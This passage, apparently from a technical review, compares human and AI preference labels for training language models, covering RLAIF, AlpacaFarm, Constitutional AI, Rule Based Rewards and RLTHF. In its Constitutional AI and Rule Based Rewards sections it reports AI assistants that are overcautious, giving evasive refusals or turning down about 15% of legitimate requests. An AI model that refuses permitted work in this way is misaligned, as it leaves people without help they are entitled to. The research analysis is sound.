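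This result is good news for anyone without access to a large judge, but it weakens the evidence for a tie between people and AI. If a 15-point drop in label agreement barely changes the win rate over the SFT model, that win rate is too insensitive to separate a good AI labeler from people. Head-to-head comparisons seem to be more sensitive. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large, using two prompts whose labels matched human labels 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the policy from the better prompt 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. The strongest evidence for the near-tie is therefore the direct comparison of the human-label and AI-label policies, and their similar win rates over the SFT model add little.

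The prompt result also shows that the effect of using AI labels depends on the labeling prompt. Changing the prompt moved the head-to-head result by more than switching from AI to human labels did. The near-tie came from a prompt that the researchers had chosen for its agreement with human labels, and a developer who skips that step may get a worse policy. The researchers caution that two policies are too few to establish a general rule.

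A second variant, direct RLAIF, uses no reward model. Instead, the judge scores each answer on a scale of 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average before rescaling is 7.1.

With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the direct method beat the SFT model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. Raters also preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model on the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the direct method avoids the information lost when a reward model learns the judge's preferences, and because the judge does not become outdated, as a reward model does when the policy's answers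 drift away from the ones it was trained on. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved using its own feedback.

Unlike human labelers, an AI judge can score every answer during training. A comparison that replaces human labelers with AI and holds everything else fixed therefore leaves out one of the main practical advantages of an AI judge.

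AI labels are also cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, about eleven times as much. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's 2023 prices for two runs of 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. They based the human figure on the rate of Google's labelling service, about 11 cents per 50 words, for 304 words. The human figure leaves out the cost of training labelers and hiring experts. At the 2026 prices that Lambert reports, a human label costs more than a hundred times as much as an AI label.

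### Whether the human labels were a strong baseline

The harmlessness result is the best reason to doubt the human labels. The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels 72.1% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 69.7%. If the human labels reliably recorded what people find harmful, the reward model trained on them should have produced the safer policy. But raters found the policy trained with the AI-label reward model safer by 12 points. The original labelers marked which of two answers was safer, a nearly arbitrary choice when both are equally safe, and the AI labels may have been more consistent. An evasive answer would also count as harmless, and the researchers give only harmless rates for these policies, so some of the 12-point gain may have made the answers less useful.

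Later work on the same data supports this conclusion. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a simple linear classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to label preference pairs. In a small human evaluation on hh-rlhf, the policy trained on these labels with IPO, a variant of DPO, outperformed one trained on 50,000 original human labels, but with DPO the original labels produced the better policy. The original labels are probably a weak baseline if a simple classifier can come this close to them.

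*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used OPT-125M, a tiny language model trained for the labelling task, to label data for policies up to a hundred times its size. These policies roughly matched or beat those trained on human labels. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), such labelers learn from a small amount of human data. OPT-125M can't have better judgement than the people it learned from, so it probably smooths out their random errors and returns something closer to an average opinion. If so, the weakness of the human labels is mostly noise, which more labels per pair could also reduce.

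Human labelers can also be unsure of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests preference labelers for what psychologists call choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their stated choice for the opposite one. The labelers did not detect the swaps. The reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in the standard evaluation metrics, so two sets of labels can differ a good deal in quality and still look alike on those metrics. The paper also reports that AI judges relied on superficial cues, and it warns against treating them as a straightforward replacement for people.

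The tasks in the Google experiment were also fairly easy, since most people can judge a short summary of a Reddit post after reading the post. Lee and colleagues make no claim beyond such tasks, and for medicine, law and employment they recommend labels from trained human experts who follow strict policies. They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out because training on either human or AI labels did not improve much on the SFT model at equal response length.

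Some specialised preferences may be hard to elicit from an AI judge by prompting alone. The small judge that did so well on *LLMAdBench*, the benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, had been the weakest judge there before it was trained on human comparisons. Training helped more when the advertisements were unlabelled and the judge had to infer how their placement affected the reader. No policy was trained on the judges' labels, but human labels would probably work better than AI labels on this kind of task.

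### AlpacaFarm and simulated labelers

A few months before the Google paper, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked in *AlpacaFarm* the narrower question of whether training methods developed on cheap AI labels would also work best on human labels.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers and sampled pairs of answers from it for another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen because they had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions, labelled these pairs. The researchers also built 13 simulated labelers from several OpenAI models and prompts. As a group, these agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single held-out person. For training, the researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

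They then trained and graded the same methods twice, once with simulated labelers and graders and once with people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models such as GPT-4, which the researchers graded but did not train, so for those models it compares only the graders. Without them the correlation is 0.94 across six models, two of which had no preference training. The other four came in the same order under both sets of labels: PPO (the standard reinforcement learning algorithm), best-of-N selection, fine-tuning on best-of-N answers, and fine-tuning on whichever answer the labeler preferred. A random ordering of four methods would have a one in 24 chance of matching. The rankings probably carry over from simulated to human labels, but the evidence is fairly thin.

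AlpacaFarm also contains a real swap of labelers, and its result is less favourable to AI. People compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT only | 44% |
| PPO on simulated labels, with 25% flipped | 43% |

The GPT-4 labels delivered about half the improvement of the human labels. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap between the top two rows is borderline significant. The gap may also overstate the benefit of human labels, because crowdworkers from the same recruited pool labelled the training data and graded the results. In the Google comparison, the human labels came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the graders worked for Google's researchers.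 This may partly explain why that comparison found a near-tie instead of a five-point gap.

The GPT-4 labels had much lower variance than the human labels (0.10 against 0.35 on the researchers' measure of disagreement with a majority vote) but produced the weaker policy. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise can also do harm, as the last row shows. With only 10,000 pairs, flipping a quarter of the labels eliminated the whole gain from preference training. Random errors average out only if there are enough labels, and small human datasets may not have enough.

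Dubois and colleagues also found that label noise affects training. With human labels or noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as the policy optimized harder against the reward model. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall. A researcher who tuned a method on clean AI labels could therefore optimize too hard when switching to human labels.

### When people prefer answers that satisfy them less

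Win rates can hide a decline in quality. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, March 2024) describes this problem in a 13-billion-parameter bilingual Chinese and English model. The researchers had GPT-3.5 label nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts, trained a reward model on the labels, and tuned the policy with PPO. About 20 people then graded the answers to 240 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. They recorded which answer they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

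After this basic form of RLAIF, the policy beat the SFT model with a win ratio of 58.1%, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The raters favoured the new answers mostly for their style, such as more detail and better structure, and these improvements tended to occur in answers that were already satisfactory. In other answers, the extra detail introduced mistakes. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the SFT model gave the line, while the RLAIF policy added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

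The fall is 11 answers out of 240, which on its own could be chance. It is more believable because satisfaction kept falling as training went on, to 54.6% at the last checkpoint, and the average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding dropped from 47.3 to 39.4.

The cause seems to be poor labels on questions with right and wrong answers. When people spot-checked GPT-3.5's labels, they found 78% accurate on open-ended questions, but only 56% on mathematics problems and 48% on multiple-choice questions, no better than a coin flip. Li and colleagues then had the labeler first compare each answer with a known correct one, which raised accuracy to at least 80% on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. After retraining, satisfaction rose to 65.0% while the win ratio stayed at 56.9%.

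Because the study has no human-label arm, it can't show whether human labels would have avoided the decline. GPT-3.5 is also a weak judge by 2026 standards. The decline is still a reason to be careful with the Google result, whose helpfulness comparison only asked raters to rank answers. Lee and colleagues read summaries from both policies to look for differences in content. In some cases the human-label policy made up details that the AI-label policy did not, and the AI-label policy was sometimes less fluent. A blind grading of 70 examples found no significant difference.

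### What the gain over the SFT model measures

AI feedback often looks impressive because the SFT model it improves on is weak. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that a typical open recipe of the time used answers from GPT-3.5 for SFT and then preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The gain from the second stage might therefore come from GPT-4's knowledge, which could also be passed on without preference training.

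The study used about 46,000 prompts and several open base models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on answers from a "teacher" model, then trained it with DPO on the preferences of a "critic" model. With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as critic, training on AI feedback typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. However, base models fine-tuned only on the critic's own answers to all the prompts matched or beat the full pipeline in every case. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, preference training added little or nothing.

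The same model served as critic and grader in these experiments, which should have favoured the policies trained on its preferences, but they lost or tied. To explain why, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improved the student but left it well below a model that copied the teacher. The student rarely wrote a good answer, and preference labels can only promote answers already in the pairs.

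The Google result on summaries has a similar weakness. Its "teachers" were Reddit users, whose summaries of their own posts were used to train the SFT model. Raters preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to those originals 79% of the time and the human-label policy's 80% of the time. So a large part of the 71% and 73% win rates may reflect how easy it was to improve on Reddit users' summaries. The comparison between the two policies is still valid because both started from the same SFT model. But if most of the possible improvement came from fixing an obvious weakness, labels from either source could have produced it, and we would expect a near-tie. Fine-tuning the small model on summaries by PaLM 2 Large might have worked as well as either kind of label, but the experiment did not test this.

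Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People compare answers more easily than they write them, so their preferences can reflect standards that their own example answers don't meet. For a language model, comparing two answers can even take more compute than writing one, because the model has to read both first. But the finding does mean that a study reporting only "AI feedback beat SFT" shows very little about label quality. An informative baseline would be an SFT model trained on the judge's own answers.

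### Swaps since 2025

*RLTHF* (2025) comes closest to repeating the comparison with a newer labeler. Its researchers trained policies with DPO on hh-rlhf and on the Reddit summaries, once with human labels and once with GPT-4o labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which comes from a different developer than GPT-4o, compared the policies' answers with the SFT model's.

On summaries, the policies trained on GPT-4o's labels and on human labels again nearly tied, with win rates of 59.2% and 60.2%. Labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini reached 56.4%. On hh-rlhf, the policy trained on human labels won 55.7% of the time, while the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%, no better than the SFT model. An AI grader would be expected, if anything, to favour the policy trained on AI labels. Google found almost no gap on helpful dialogue (63% and 64%). The difference may come from the algorithm, since a wrong label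 acts directly on the policy in DPO, or from Google's careful choice of labelling prompt.

The direct swaps slightly favor human labels overall, but not in every comparison. Human and AI labels perform similarly on summaries, while results on open-ended dialogue range from a tie to a modest advantage for human labels. Against a common baseline, human labels had the higher win rate on summaries by two points in the Google experiment and by one in *RLTHF*. On dialogue and general instructions, they led by one point in the Google experiment, five in AlpacaFarm and 6.5 in *RLTHF*. In Google's head-to-head comparisons, the two policies tied on summaries, and the AI-label policy won 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, the AI-label policy was 12 points ahead. Gaps of one or two points in either direction are too small to separate from chance, so the evidence for human labels comes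 mainly from AlpacaFarm and the hh-rlhf result in *RLTHF*.

Evidence from reward models also somewhat favors human labelers. In controlled tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the reward model scored 0.9 points higher than with plain AI labeling when the AI labeler was shown similar examples that people had already checked. Having people check the data directly improved the reward model more.

None of these swaps compares a frontier judge from 2026 with human labels collected as carefully as those in HelpSteer3. *RLTHF* used a newer AI labeler but the same old human labels, which are weak in places. Better judges should improve the AI labels, particularly on questions with a correct answer, where GPT-3.5 did very badly. Specialist labelers, several labels per pair and stricter filtering should improve the human labels. The results from 2023 to 2025 don't show which improvement is larger,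 and detecting a two-point gap between them would take several thousand independent blind judgements per task.

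## Training on human and AI labels together

Human labels do slightly better than AI labels in the direct swaps, but AI labels are far cheaper, so a developer may well want some of each. The developer can pool them, with people and an AI judge labeling the same kind of pair and one reward model learning from all the labels. This helps only if the AI labels are close enough to human ones to serve as additional human labels. The developer can also divide the work by domain, for example by using human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for safety, in which case the AI judge needs to be reliable only in its own domain.

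### Pooling labels for one task

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a small experiment that combined human and AI labels on the Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label OpenAI's dataset of human comparisons, then trained a reward model on both sets of labels. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred the combined-label policy's 48% of the time. Neither difference is statistically significant.

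With the length correction, the pooled policy's win rate is 61%, below the human-label policy's 67%. But in the main experiment, the same correction put the human-label policy at 61%. These two measurements of nearly the same quantity differ by as much as the pooled and human-label policies do, so the safest reading is that adding AI labels made no detectable difference.

It would have been surprising if they had. The two labelers probably judged the same pairs, although this isn't certain, because the description also mentions new summaries sampled from the human-label policy and the SFT model. Suppose a person chose summary A over summary B, and the AI judge gave A a probability of *p*. The reward model then trains on the pair twice, once with a target of 1 and once with a target of *p*. The combined loss is smallest when

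$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

which is never below one half. If the AI judge gives A only 0.2, the pooled target is 0.6, a near-tie that still favours A. If it gives A 0.9, the target is 0.95. On any single pair, then, the AI label can weaken the person's verdict but never reverse it. The pooled dataset is roughly the human dataset with a confidence estimate attached, and it contains no prompts or answers that the human dataset lacked.

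The experiment did not test the main attraction of AI labels, which is that a developer can afford them for pairs that no person has judged. It also covered only one task and one ratio, about one AI label per human label. On that task, human labels alone and AI labels alone produced policies of about the same quality, so a mixture had little room to do better. The experiment therefore provides almost no information about combining, say, 5,000 human labels with 100,000 AI labels on harder questions.

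Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs, which they did not test. A developer could train a policy on AI labels first, have people compare that policy's answers, and finish with RLHF, so that the human labels apply to answers that are already fairly good. Or the developer could collect far more AI labels than human ones.

### Varying the human share

To measure how much human labelling is enough, a researcher could fix the prompts and answers, have people label a random 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the pairs, and train a policy at each percentage. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. The closest compares three shares of human labels and trains only reward models.

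In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with 155,577 votes from Arena, a public website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash pick the better answer in each pair, and it agreed with the voters 68% of the time. The researchers then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 AI labels for other pairs, or on both sets together. They made the AI set larger because AI labels are cheaper. They tested each reward model on 547 held-out votes about difficult, specialised prompts.

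| Human share of labels | Source | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and about 50% | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Reddit summaries | Win rate over SFT, judged by people | 74% and 71% |
| 100%, 29% and 0%, all labels weighted equally | Driss and colleagues | Expert prompts on Arena | Reward-model loss | Best at 100%, worst at 0% |
| 100%, 29% and 0%, with learned weights | Driss and colleagues | Expert prompts on Arena | Reward-model loss | Best at 29%; 0% much closer to 100% than before |

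Adding 110,000 AI labels to the 45,000 human ones, with equal weights, gave no improvement over the human labels alone. This is consistent with label bias.

The AI labels became useful once Driss and colleagues stopped weighting them all equally. They gave every training pair its own weight and trained the reward model for a while. They then calculated how a small change in each weight would have altered the loss on a separate set of 3,000 human-labelled expert pairs, raised the weights where an increase would have lowered that loss, and reduced the others. After several rounds, the model trained on the mixture beat the one trained on human labels alone, even though the human-only model also had learned weights.

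So the value of the 110,000 AI labels depended on 3,000 good human labels, which the researchers used to decide which AI labels to trust. The 0% row with learned weights therefore also relied on human labels. In a related test on science, mathematics and coding, Driss and colleagues divided a fixed budget of pairs with expert or verified labels between ordinary training and setting the weights. Reserving 250 pairs for the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss at every budget than using all the pairs for either purpose.

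The result could well differ elsewhere. The test votes came from Arena users, as did the human training labels, which favours the human labels. Gemini labelled from a general prompt about helpfulness, accuracy and similar qualities, and a prompt chosen for its agreement with the voters might have narrowed the gap. With only 547 test pairs, small differences could be chance, and no one trained a policy on these reward models.

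The same researchers also varied the share of bad votes by mixing 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones, making the data 50% to 91% ordinary votes. Under equal weighting, the bad votes did the most harm when they were a large share of the data. Learned weights repaired the damage in almost every case.

*Aligning to Illusions* tested random errors in finer steps, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in hh-rlhf at rates from 0 to 50% and training reward models at each rate. The accuracy of the reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text-understanding model, stayed above 61% until more than 30% of labels were wrong. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The average gap between the model's scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving by the time 16% of labels were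 wrong. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 33%. The DeBERTa model also relied more on length as the labels got worse, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.39.

Gemini disagreed with Arena's voters on 32% of pairs. If those disagreements were random, moving from all human to all AI labels would be like increasing the share of swapped labels from zero to 32%, and reward-model accuracy changes little over most of that range. A sweep that measured only accuracy could therefore produce a nearly flat line even though the human share matters. AI labels are also unlikely to differ from human ones at random, so the swapping experiment can't predict their effect on a policy.

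In *RLTHF*, a baseline that combined AI labels with human labels for a random 6 to 7% of pairs did worse than a method that selected which pairs people should label.

### Dividing the work: Constitutional AI

The best-known example of dividing human and AI labels by domain is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It often gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The researchers wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without buying new human labels for harmlessness. The method has four steps.

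1. They started with a model trained by RLHF on human helpfulness labels only and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app.
2. They had the model criticise its own answer in light of a written principle, then rewrite the answer. They repeated this to produce four revisions per prompt, picking one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.
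3. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers put both answers to an AI judge as a multiple-choice question, with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the judge gave to each option became a soft label.
4. They trained a single reward model on these AI harmlessness labels and on human helpfulness labels, then trained the fine-tuned model against it with reinforcement learning.

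The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so 43% of the comparisons were human. That share reflects how much data of each kind the researchers had, with one AI comparison for every harmful prompt. They note that they could have mixed human and AI labels within both domains, but they used no human harmlessness labels because they wanted to demonstrate the method. The experiment tests whether AI labels can replace human ones for harmlessness, but it doesn't show which ratio of human to AI labels works best.

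In one version of the method, the AI labels also had less influence than their number suggests. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by forcing every probability into the range from 40 to 60%, which limited how far an AI label could widen the score gap. The hard human labels had no such limit. This is a crude form of the weighting that Driss and colleagues learned from data.

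Crowdworkers compared the policies by sending messages to two models at a time and choosing the better answer to each. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these into Elo scores, a type of chess rating that summarizes each model's wins and losses in a single number. The policies trained with AI harmlessness labels scored significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained with human ones, and were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, the resulting policy seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

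The human-label baseline was at a disadvantage, however. When Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels, it asked workers to pick the more or less harmful answer, which probably favoured evasive ones. For the new comparisons, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Evaluators therefore judged the policy trained on human labels by different instructions from those used to collect its labels, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered its harmlessness score. The evaluations also used a different workforce. A fair comparison would need new human labels collected under the new instructions.

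The policies also started from different models, the AI-label one from the model fine-tuned on revised answers and the human-label one from a pretrained model. Fine-tuning on the revisions alone produced a model that was more harmful than the policy trained on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so it can't explain the AI-label policy's whole advantage. But no experiment applied the human labels to the same starting model, so the separate contribution of the AI labels is unknown. This is why Lee and colleagues thought it was still unclear after Constitutional AI whether AI feedback could replace human feedback, and ran their own comparison.

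Human judgement still influenced the harmlessness training, since people wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and say a wider group of people should redevelop them.

### Adding AI-graded rules to a human reward

General principles leave the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI approach that gives the judge much less discretion. The approach also combines human and AI feedback differently, by adding an AI-graded reward to the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels.

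The researchers broke their safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses the request, or criticises the user. They called these propositions. Rules then specify which combinations are good. A refusal of a criminal request should include a brief apology and no lecture, for example, while an answer to a safe question should not refuse at all. An AI grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of an answer, and the total reward is

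$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{human}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of varying quality to each of several thousand prompts, ranked them by the rules, and minimised

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

for each pair. Suppose the helpfulness reward model scores a polite refusal 0.2 and a dangerous answer 0.5. Without rules, the loss is 1.3, and it falls to zero only when the total reward for the refusal is at least one point above the total for the dangerous answer. There are only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. Apart from the helpfulness labels, the main human input was 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand to improve the grader's prompts.

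For a human-data baseline, experienced labelers received the same safety prompts. For each prompt, they sampled four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. These labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data. Researchers who knew the policy well then graded the final answers without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers without unsafe content and the percentage of safe requests that the model did not refuse.

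| Policy | Not unsafe | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of legitimate requests. The policy trained with rules was a little less safe but refused far fewer legitimate requests. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy is within the margin of error, but this test had 283 safe prompts and only 70 that called for a firm refusal, which makes a policy without safety training look better than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no disallowed content in 69% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers, compared with 96% for the policy trained with rules and almost 100% for the one trained on human safety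 labels.

The human baseline's tendency to refuse probably came more from the answers in its training data than from the labelers' judgement. Mu and colleagues found that their first human-data policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. They corrected the imbalance by adding refusals as bad answers to safe prompts, then retrained the policy to get the baseline in the table. A tiny amount of badly balanced data had caused the over-refusal, even though helpfulness labels made up about 99% of the total.

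They also added the rules to a reward model that had already learned from human safety labels. Together with the other runs, this gives a rare set of results for both sources, alone and combined. These are F1 scores from an automatic grader, for medium-sized policies:

| Human labels in the reward model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 89.9 | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness and safety | 85.7 | 93.9 |

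The rules corrected the reward model's over-caution, and once they were in place, also training the reward model on human safety labels made no measurable difference. This result depends partly on the grader, which checks the same propositions that the rules reward and so probably favors policies trained with them. The policies in the main comparison also differed in the ideal answers they learned from, which labelers supplied for the human-data policy and which were synthetic for the rule-based policy.

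The human helpfulness labels, by contrast, seemed to matter even for safety. When the researchers used only the rules on safety prompts, without the human-trained reward, the policy refused legitimate requests slightly more often. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be much harder to write for something like essay quality. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human labels for qualities like overall coherence.

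## Sending only selected comparisons to people

In the mixed datasets so far, chance, budget or subject matter determined which pairs people labelled. A developer who can afford only a few human labels would do better to use them where the AI judge is wrong. In the usual design, an AI judge labels every pair, a rule picks out the labels that look doubtful, and people relabel only those pairs.

Suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs and gets 75% of them right. If people relabel 6,000 pairs at random, they fix about 1,500 mistakes, and the dataset's accuracy rises to 76.5%. If a perfect selection rule sends them 6,000 pairs that are all mistakes, accuracy rises to 81%. A good rule can therefore make each human label up to four times as useful, but most of the judge's mistakes remain. Fixing more of them with the same 6,000 labels requires spreading each correction to similar pairs that nobody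 relabels, for example by training a reward model on the corrections.

### Stored labels in place of people

Most researchers who test this design use a dataset that already has labels instead of hiring annotators. They hide the labels and reveal one each time the rule selects a comparison. This is cheap, gives every rule the same label for the same comparison, and lets the researchers train a policy on all the stored labels as a baseline.

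However, a stored label can be a poor substitute for a careful judgement. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* reports that labelers agree only about 63% of the time on hh-rlhf. By the same reasoning as for the Reddit summaries, even a perfect judge would contradict at least about a quarter of the stored labels. A search for the AI's mistakes will therefore also turn up many human mistakes.

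*VA-Judger* (2026), a project on judging generated videos with sound, had real people label all 9,146 of its hard pairs, meaning those where the two clips were of similar overall quality. It did so because, in a pilot on 200 hard pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judgements only 60% of the time. How useful these labels are depends on how often people agree with each other when comparing such similar clips.

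### How RLTHF chooses the pairs

Researchers at Microsoft and UCLA made one of the boldest claims for this design in *RLTHF*, which appeared in February 2025. They reported that their method matched full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human labels. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
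3. They sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and plot the gaps as a curve. They look for two places where the curve changes sharply. The "elbow" marks the end of the high-scoring region on the left, and the "knee" marks the start of the low-scoring region on the right.
4. They find the "reflection point", where the gap is as far below zero as the elbow is above it. The method flips the labels beyond this point without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from the reflection point, in the region to the right of the knee.
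5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs and the AI labels they trust most, then score and sort all the pairs again.

The gap is informative because a reward model mostly learns patterns that many labels share. If GPT-4o usually prefers the answer that addresses the question but chose the other answer in one pair, the reward model may give that pair a negative gap, even though it was trained on the wrong label.

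Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 2.0 and the knee is at 0.2, which puts the reflection point at −2.0. The method keeps the label on a pair with a gap of 3.1 and flips the label on a pair with a gap of −2.6. A pair with a gap of −0.8 is a candidate for a human label. A pair with a gap of 0.5 lies between the knee and the elbow, where the AI label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

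Two settings control the next round of training. The back-off ratio sets how far short of the knee the trusted AI labels stop, and it falls from 60% to 10% as the labels improve. The amplification ratio sets how many times each human-labelled pair is repeated, four by default, because a few thousand human labels would otherwise have little influence among tens of thousands of AI labels.

### What the human labels achieved

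The researchers ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On hh-rlhf, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the whole dataset. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Reward models trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% and 89.6%, respectively.

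These percentages understate the human contribution. All the human labels went to the quarter that the researchers worked on, so people labelled about 24% of the hh-rlhf pairs in that quarter, nearly as large a share as GPT-4o got wrong. The method used about 9,700 human labels on hh-rlhf and 6,500 on the summaries. A developer with a much smaller dataset might need a similar number of labels, which would be a much larger percentage.

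Random selection did far worse. Per human label, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy on hh-rlhf, which implies that random labels added only about one point. But the random baseline simply mixed human labels with AI ones. The targeted method also repeated the human labels and dropped doubtful AI labels, and an ablation suggests that this made most of the difference:

| After five rounds, starting from GPT-4o mini labels | hh-rlhf | Reddit summaries |
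|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and back-off, targeted human labels helped about as little as random ones. No experiment applied these two steps to randomly chosen human labels, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs and how much from giving human labels more weight. The learned weights that Driss and colleagues used to make AI labels useful, described in the previous section, also suggest that weighting accounts for much of the benefit.

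Collecting human labels in rounds also helped. By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher than when people labelled the same number of pairs all at once. As the first AI labeller, GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on hh-rlhf and 5.6 points behind on the summaries, but the difference almost vanished with human labels for 10% of the pairs.

### What counted as a human label

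The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the label on every pair where the model scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the labels in hh-rlhf and 20% in the summaries. They used the edited labels instead of the original ones as the ground truth in every experiment.

The training labels were edited to agree with one reward model because human mistakes fall among the same difficult pairs that the method sends to people. Without the editing, a simulated labeler would often replace a good AI label with a bad human one. But the editing also made the test much easier, because another reward model can learn one reward model's preferences more easily than the varied opinions of many people. If two people agree on only 63% of hh-rlhf pairs, no labeler could match the original labels 90% of the time. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well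 the method recovers a reward model's version of human preferences.

The editing also required human labels for the whole dataset, which a developer trying to avoid that expense wouldn't have. In a real project, people would label the selected pairs directly, and their labels would include mistakes. The researchers argue that a lighter workload would reduce those mistakes, which is plausible but can't be tested in a simulation with stored labels.

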